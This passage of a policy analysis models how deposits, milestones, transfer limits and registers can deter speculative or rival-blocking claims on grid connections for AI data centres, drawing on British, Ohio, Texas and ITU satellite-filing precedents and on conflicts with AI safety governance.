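Suppose a firm lodges F pounds per MW and holds its place for T years. If it sells the place, it makes a gain of V per MW and recovers its deposit. If it fails to sell, it loses the deposit. In both cases it goes without the use of its money, which costs a fraction r of the deposit each year. If the chance of a sale is p, the expected profit per MW is:

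pV − (1 − p)F − rTF

This is positive, so holding the place pays, when:

p > F(1 + rT) / (V + F)

Ofgem does not publish resale values, so the middle column of results below assumes that V is £500,000 per MW, about 5 per cent of the cost of building a data centre. The table also assumes a cost of capital of 8 per cent a year and that the firm holds its place for five years. The last column shows what the same deposit costs a genuine builder, who gets it back but pays rTF in the meantime.

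| Deposit per MW | Chance of sale needed if V = £250,000 | If V = £500,000 | If V = £1 million | Cost to a genuine builder per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £25,000 | 13% | 7% | 3% | £10,000 (0.1% of capital cost) |
| £100,000 | 40% | 23% | 13% | £40,000 (0.4%) |
| £237,500 (lowest British fee) | 68% | 45% | 27% | £95,000 (1%) |
| £712,500 (highest British fee) | Never pays | 82% | 58% | £285,000 (3%) |

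With the middle value of V, a speculator needs to sell almost half its sites at the lowest British fee and more than four in five at the highest. A firm that sells only one site in five would need to gain 15 per cent of the cost of building the data centre at the lowest fee and 45 per cent at the highest. Without carrying costs, those figures would be 10 and 30 per cent.

These results depend heavily on the cost of capital. If r is 10.95 per cent, Ofgem's average cost of capital for data centre projects, the required chances rise to 50 and 91 per cent, and the cost to a genuine builder rises to £130,000 or £390,000 per MW. But Ofgem would also accept a performance bond from a "Qualified Company" instead of cash. Such a bond may cost a large corporate group very little, so the same deposit would be a weaker deterrent to a speculator with a rich parent company. If the bond cost nothing, the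 required chances would fall to 32 and 59 per cent.

The model also uses the developer's own estimate of the chance of a sale. A landowner who wrongly puts that chance at 90 per cent would pay even the highest fee, unless lenders refused to back the project.

A lump sum can also keep failing projects in the queue. Once a firm has deposited the money, almost any chance of a sale makes staying worthwhile, as long as the paperwork costs little.

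Britain's proposed fee for batteries deals with this by rising over time. Gowling WLG's *CMP470 Proposes Introducing An Oversubscribed Technologies Commitment Fee* (2026) reports that Field Energy proposed it because many weak projects have very low cancellation charges and little reason to leave the queue. Ofgem, which is minded to approve the fee, expects some of these projects to drop out eventually, but is concerned that they may not do so before network companies build lines for them. It estimates that an oversized battery queue could lead to about £460 million of inefficient network spending, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner.

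The battery fee would start at £3,000 per MW when operating and planned capacity exceeded the government's target by more than half. If too few projects left, it would rise every six months and reach £25,000 after two and a half years. The fee would stop once the excess fell below 25 per cent, so each developer would gain by waiting for others to leave. Batteries now total about 90 GW against a target of about 29 GW, so about 54 GW would have to leave before the fee stopped. The fee is also small. If a battery's place were worth £500,000 per MW, a 7 per cent chance of selling it would justify paying even the maximum for five years, though battery places are probably worth much less.

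### A firm that wants to block a rival

A firm might also take a place in the queue to keep a rival out of a substation with room for only one 500 MW data centre. It doesn't need to sell the place, so a deposit that makes resale unprofitable may not deter it. At the lowest British fee, the firm would forfeit about £119 million. If it held the place for five years and its cost of capital was 8 per cent a year, its total loss would be £166 million at the lowest fee and about £499 million at the highest.

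Ofgem's model of a profitable 100 MW data centre gives a rough idea of what the rival would lose. Without a fee, the project is worth £210 million to its developer if it connects in 2029 and £163 million if in 2032. A three-year delay therefore costs £47 million, or about £235 million for a 500 MW project. Five years of blocking would cost less than this at the lowest fee, but more than twice as much at the highest.

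A company that blocks a rival may not gain everything the rival loses, because the rival might build elsewhere or lose its customers to someone else. But a lead of a year or two in AI could be worth much more than the ordinary profits in Ofgem's model. There is still no published evidence that any company has blocked another in this way, but a rich company could afford to do so at the lower fee.

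The firm might not even forfeit the deposit, because the British proposal has no penalty for capacity left idle after energisation. It could build a small data centre, recover its £119 million and leave most of the 500 MW unused. It would have paid about £48 million in carrying costs, plus the cost of a building it could use.

A larger deposit would help, but it would also hurt every genuine builder. Four other kinds of rule are better aimed at blocking:

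- Milestones make it harder to hold an empty field for years. They are not enough by themselves, because a large cloud company could say that it will run the site itself, show a good credit rating and order transformers that it can later use elsewhere.
- A use-it-or-lose-it rule takes back capacity that a site leaves idle after a set period. Ohio's minimum bill only charges for idle capacity. On the rough estimate of $460,000 per MW for those charges, 500 MW would cost about $230 million, which a determined firm might pay.
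- A limit on holdings prevents one corporate group from taking most of the capacity at a congested substation or in a region.
- A limit on transfer prevents the firm from passing its place to an ally when it reaches that limit or is about to miss a milestone.

These rules would be easier to write into new contracts than to impose on existing ones. Under British human rights law, Ofgem must strike a fair balance between the public interest and existing property rights. It argues that its proposals do so, partly by exempting well-developed projects.

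### Matching features to claims

No single feature in these cases deals with every kind of doubtful claim. The table includes some evasions that the rules would allow but that no company has been caught using.

| Feature | Claims it stops best | Evasion it leaves | Honest applicants it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fee and a deadline to confirm | Abandoned requests | Paying the fee | Very few |
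| Large forfeitable security | Places held for resale | Cheap guarantees; sites just under the threshold | New firms; projects facing long waits |
| Milestones | Projects without a customer, equipment or finance | Token orders and weak agreements | Firms whose customers leave because the grid is late |
| Minimum bill or use-it-or-lose-it rule | Inflated requests; blocking | Running equipment just to keep capacity | Sites that grow slowly |
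| Duplicate checks by ultimate owner | Several requests for one project | Requests made through partners | Developers that need a reserve site |
| Limits on holdings | Blocking; large portfolios of sites | Places held by allies | Large builders with real plans |
| Limits on transfer | Resale | Selling the land or the company | Firms that prepare sites for others |
| Audits | False statements | True statements about insincere plans | Everyone, if connections stop during the audit |
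| Auctions | Cheap early places | Bidding to exclude a rival | Small firms; users with wider public benefits |

Deposits and better records both reduce duplicate requests. On Ofgem's figures, a developer that wants 300 MW in Britain as soon as possible loses about £47 million for each year of delay. If it accepts a second connection and later abandons it, it forfeits £71 million at the lowest fee, so the spare place is worth having only if it saves more than about 18 months. Such a developer may still hold two places, but even the lowest fee should discourage it from holding five.

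Ofgem would charge the fee when a developer accepts an offer, and the developer would have three months to decide, so it could compare offers before paying anything. This is a sensible way to treat requests made for information. Powell and colleagues argue that reforms should reduce the incentive to use the connection process to get information. Grid companies could reduce that incentive further by publishing where they have spare capacity.

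A duplicate check has to identify each applicant's ultimate owner because developers often set up a new company for each site. This seems practical, as Ofgem has already compared queue data with Companies House, the UK's public register of companies. An ownership check cannot catch two unrelated companies that each apply on behalf of the same future tenant, so officials should also ask for the name of the compute offtaker. They would also need help from other countries, because a data centre can go almost anywhere with reliable electricity and fast internet connections, and its developer may be holding spare places in queues abroad.

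Transfer limits could make a large deposit unnecessary. If a rule reduced the resale gain from £500,000 to £100,000 per MW, a deposit of £100,000 would make speculation profitable only if the chance of a sale was above 70 per cent. The deposit would cost a genuine builder about 0.4 per cent of the capital cost, compared with 3 per cent at the highest British fee.

Profits from reselling grid connection contracts are hard to limit because much of the gain is in the price of the land. A seller could transfer the contract at cost and charge more for the land, or sell the company that owns both. A regulator could treat a change in the company's ownership as a transfer and require the new owner to meet every existing deadline, but it could not easily separate the value of the connection from the value of the land. A complete ban on transfers would also prevent useful sales, such as one from a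 speculator to a company that will build.

Auctions instead reduce the resale gain by raising the price of getting a place. If bidders know that a place is worth £500,000 per MW, competition should push the price close to that figure, so the winner can expect little profit from reselling it. But a genuine builder would also have to pay that price, which is about 5 per cent of its capital cost, and would not get it back.

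Audits matter most where developers have to make statements that grid companies can't check remotely. ERCOT, for example, can visit a site that is due to energise soon, but no inspection can confirm that a developer intends to build. Ofgem suggests that a developer whose credit rating falls below the required level may have to report it and provide new evidence within six months. Without a similar duty to report a lost customer, a project could lose its customer after passing an audit and stay in the queue with no prospect of opening.

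### Paper satellites

At least one international register has already had problems with paper claims. Governments file for satellite frequencies and orbital positions with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, usually on behalf of an operator. Earlier filings generally have priority. Because a filing costs very little compared with a satellite, governments filed for many satellites that nobody launched, which the industry calls paper satellites. Around 1990, Tonga filed for 16 orbital positions. It settled for fewer after other countries and operators objected, and leased some of them to foreign companies.

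The ITU gives operators seven years to bring a filing into use. In 2019, its member states added milestones for large satellite constellations. An operator must launch 10 per cent of its constellation within two years of the end of the seven-year period, half within five years and all within seven. If it falls behind, it must reduce its filing in line with what it has launched.

An international agreement on AI could treat data centre capacity in the same way. A state that registered a 600 MW site might have to install half the equipment by a certain date. If it had installed only 150 MW by then, its registered capacity would fall to 300 MW, twice what it had installed. This seems fairer than cancelling the whole entry, and it would limit the value of exaggerated plans. Inspectors would still have to check the equipment, because a state could move chips between buildings, just as satellite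 operators have sometimes kept several filings alive by moving one satellite between positions.

### Where rules against gaming conflict with AI governance

Rules that work well for a grid operator can work against the aims of an AI regulator. High deposits, for example, favour a few large firms. If a well-known company pays 2 per cent a year for a guarantee, the lowest British fee costs it about £24,000 per MW over five years. A new company that has to raise the money at 15 per cent pays about £178,000. Ofgem says it wants to avoid distorting competition where possible, but a deposit high enough to worry a large firm may be more than a small firm can raise.

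An AI regulator might find a few large firms easier to supervise, because it would have fewer owners to trace and each would have more to lose from breaking the rules. But strict entry rules for electricity could also help a small number of companies gain too much power, and preventing that is one reason to govern AI. Regulators could reduce this problem by accepting a binding contract with a customer in place of part of the deposit. They would have to check that the customer was independent, since a speculator could otherwise sign a contract with its own subsidiary.

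Rules that reward rapid construction create a more direct conflict. If an AI regulator told a company to stop expanding a 500 MW site until it had finished safety tests on a new model, the company might miss a milestone and lose its place in the queue. In Ohio, it would also owe a minimum bill while its equipment stood idle. A company that voluntarily cut its British request from 500 MW to 300 MW would forfeit between £47.5 million and £142.5 million.

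The grid operator could suspend its deadlines whenever a safety regulator ordered a pause. Developers running late might then try to obtain such an order, so the regulator should not be able to grant one merely because a company asked. Voluntary pauses are harder to accommodate because, if they also suspended deadlines, any speculator could claim to be pausing out of caution. As a compromise, the operator could let a company return capacity without losing its deposit if it did so early enough for another project to use it.

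Connection rules also give developers a reason to generate their own power, since an off-grid site avoids the deposit, milestones and any safety conditions in the connection contract. Texas exempted such sites from its pause. According to Legal 500, Britain's Data Centre Covenant would let projects that the government considers "exceptionally strategic" seek approval for temporary on-site power. Officials could at least require registration when projects seek that approval.

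Planning permission is a better place for safety rules that should apply to every site, because a developer needs it whatever the source of power. The British government's draft national planning policy for data centres would turn several of the Covenant's tests into criteria for judging larger projects in England. As far as Legal 500's account shows, these criteria include credible commitments on grid capacity but nothing on AI safety. A government could add a duty to register, though planning authorities would probably need specialist help to enforce anything more technical.

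### A register kept separate from the reservations

A government could avoid some of these conflicts by running the register and the reservations separately. The register would cover every site with more than a certain amount of computing equipment, whether or not the site is connected to the grid. A site at the 10 MW threshold that Ofgem prefers for its milestones could power about 7,700 H100s. Each entry would list the ultimate owner, the main users of the computing capacity, the number of chips and the site's actual power use. The size of a company's entry would not affect how much power the company could get.

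Registration still needs a sanction, since companies have ignored surveys that had none. The government could therefore make an accurate entry in the register a condition of energisation or, for sites off the grid, of an operating licence. Registering 100 MW rather than 50 MW would give a company no advantage, but it could not open a data centre without registering.

Grid companies would manage the reservations. They would charge little for information and take a moderate deposit when a developer accepted an offer. Developers would then have to meet milestones and return unused capacity. No corporate group could hold more than a set share of the capacity at a congested substation, and officials would have to approve transfers, including the sale of a company that held a reservation. A government that wanted to reserve capacity for developers that accepted model evaluations could make the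 evaluations a condition of the reservation contract, if the law allowed it to favour those developers.

A register is harder to game if it records only installed chips and measured power use, not plans. Suppose a company needs 300 MW but expects the government to cap AI capacity later and to set each company's allowance according to the register. If the register includes plans, the company will declare 600 MW. If it doesn't, the company would have to buy equipment to raise its figure. It might also run that equipment needlessly before the government took its measurements, so the government should base any allowance on figures from a date before it announced the cap.

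However, a company may not believe that the register will stay separate, because a later government could use it to allocate power, whatever the present one promises. PJM changed the purpose of its proposed registry between July and November 2026, before registering anyone. Some companies would therefore exaggerate as a precaution, and officials would need to inspect a sample of sites even if an entry carried no benefit.

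Splitting would be harder than under most existing schemes. A company that divided 60 MW among four towns would have 15 MW at each, above the 10 MW threshold. It could use seven sites below the threshold, but connecting and running so many small sites would be expensive. The register could also count sites with the same ultimate owner together when fast data links connect them, as MIRI's draft treaty would. The company might still hide common ownership by renting space from unrelated landlords, so the register needs to name users as well as owners.

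A firm trying to block a rival would find it harder to sit on an empty site or use a false partner. It could still reserve capacity up to its limit, build a real data centre and leave the rival to look elsewhere. In the grid company's records, this would look the same as ordinary competition. A competition authority might be able to tell the difference from the firm's internal documents, but probably only after the rival had lost several years.

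Projects that want reserved capacity would still have a reason to exaggerate their benefits. Officials could count only promises they can check and write into the contract, such as security standards or access for model evaluators, and give no credit for jobs "safeguarded". Ministers may not accept this, because it would leave them less freedom to choose the projects they like.

The scheme is weakest against a state that wants to hide its own data centres. The state controls the planning system, the grid company and the register, and it can supply a secret site from its own generators. Separating registration from reservation gives the state one less reason to overstate its capacity, but no reason to reveal a secret site.
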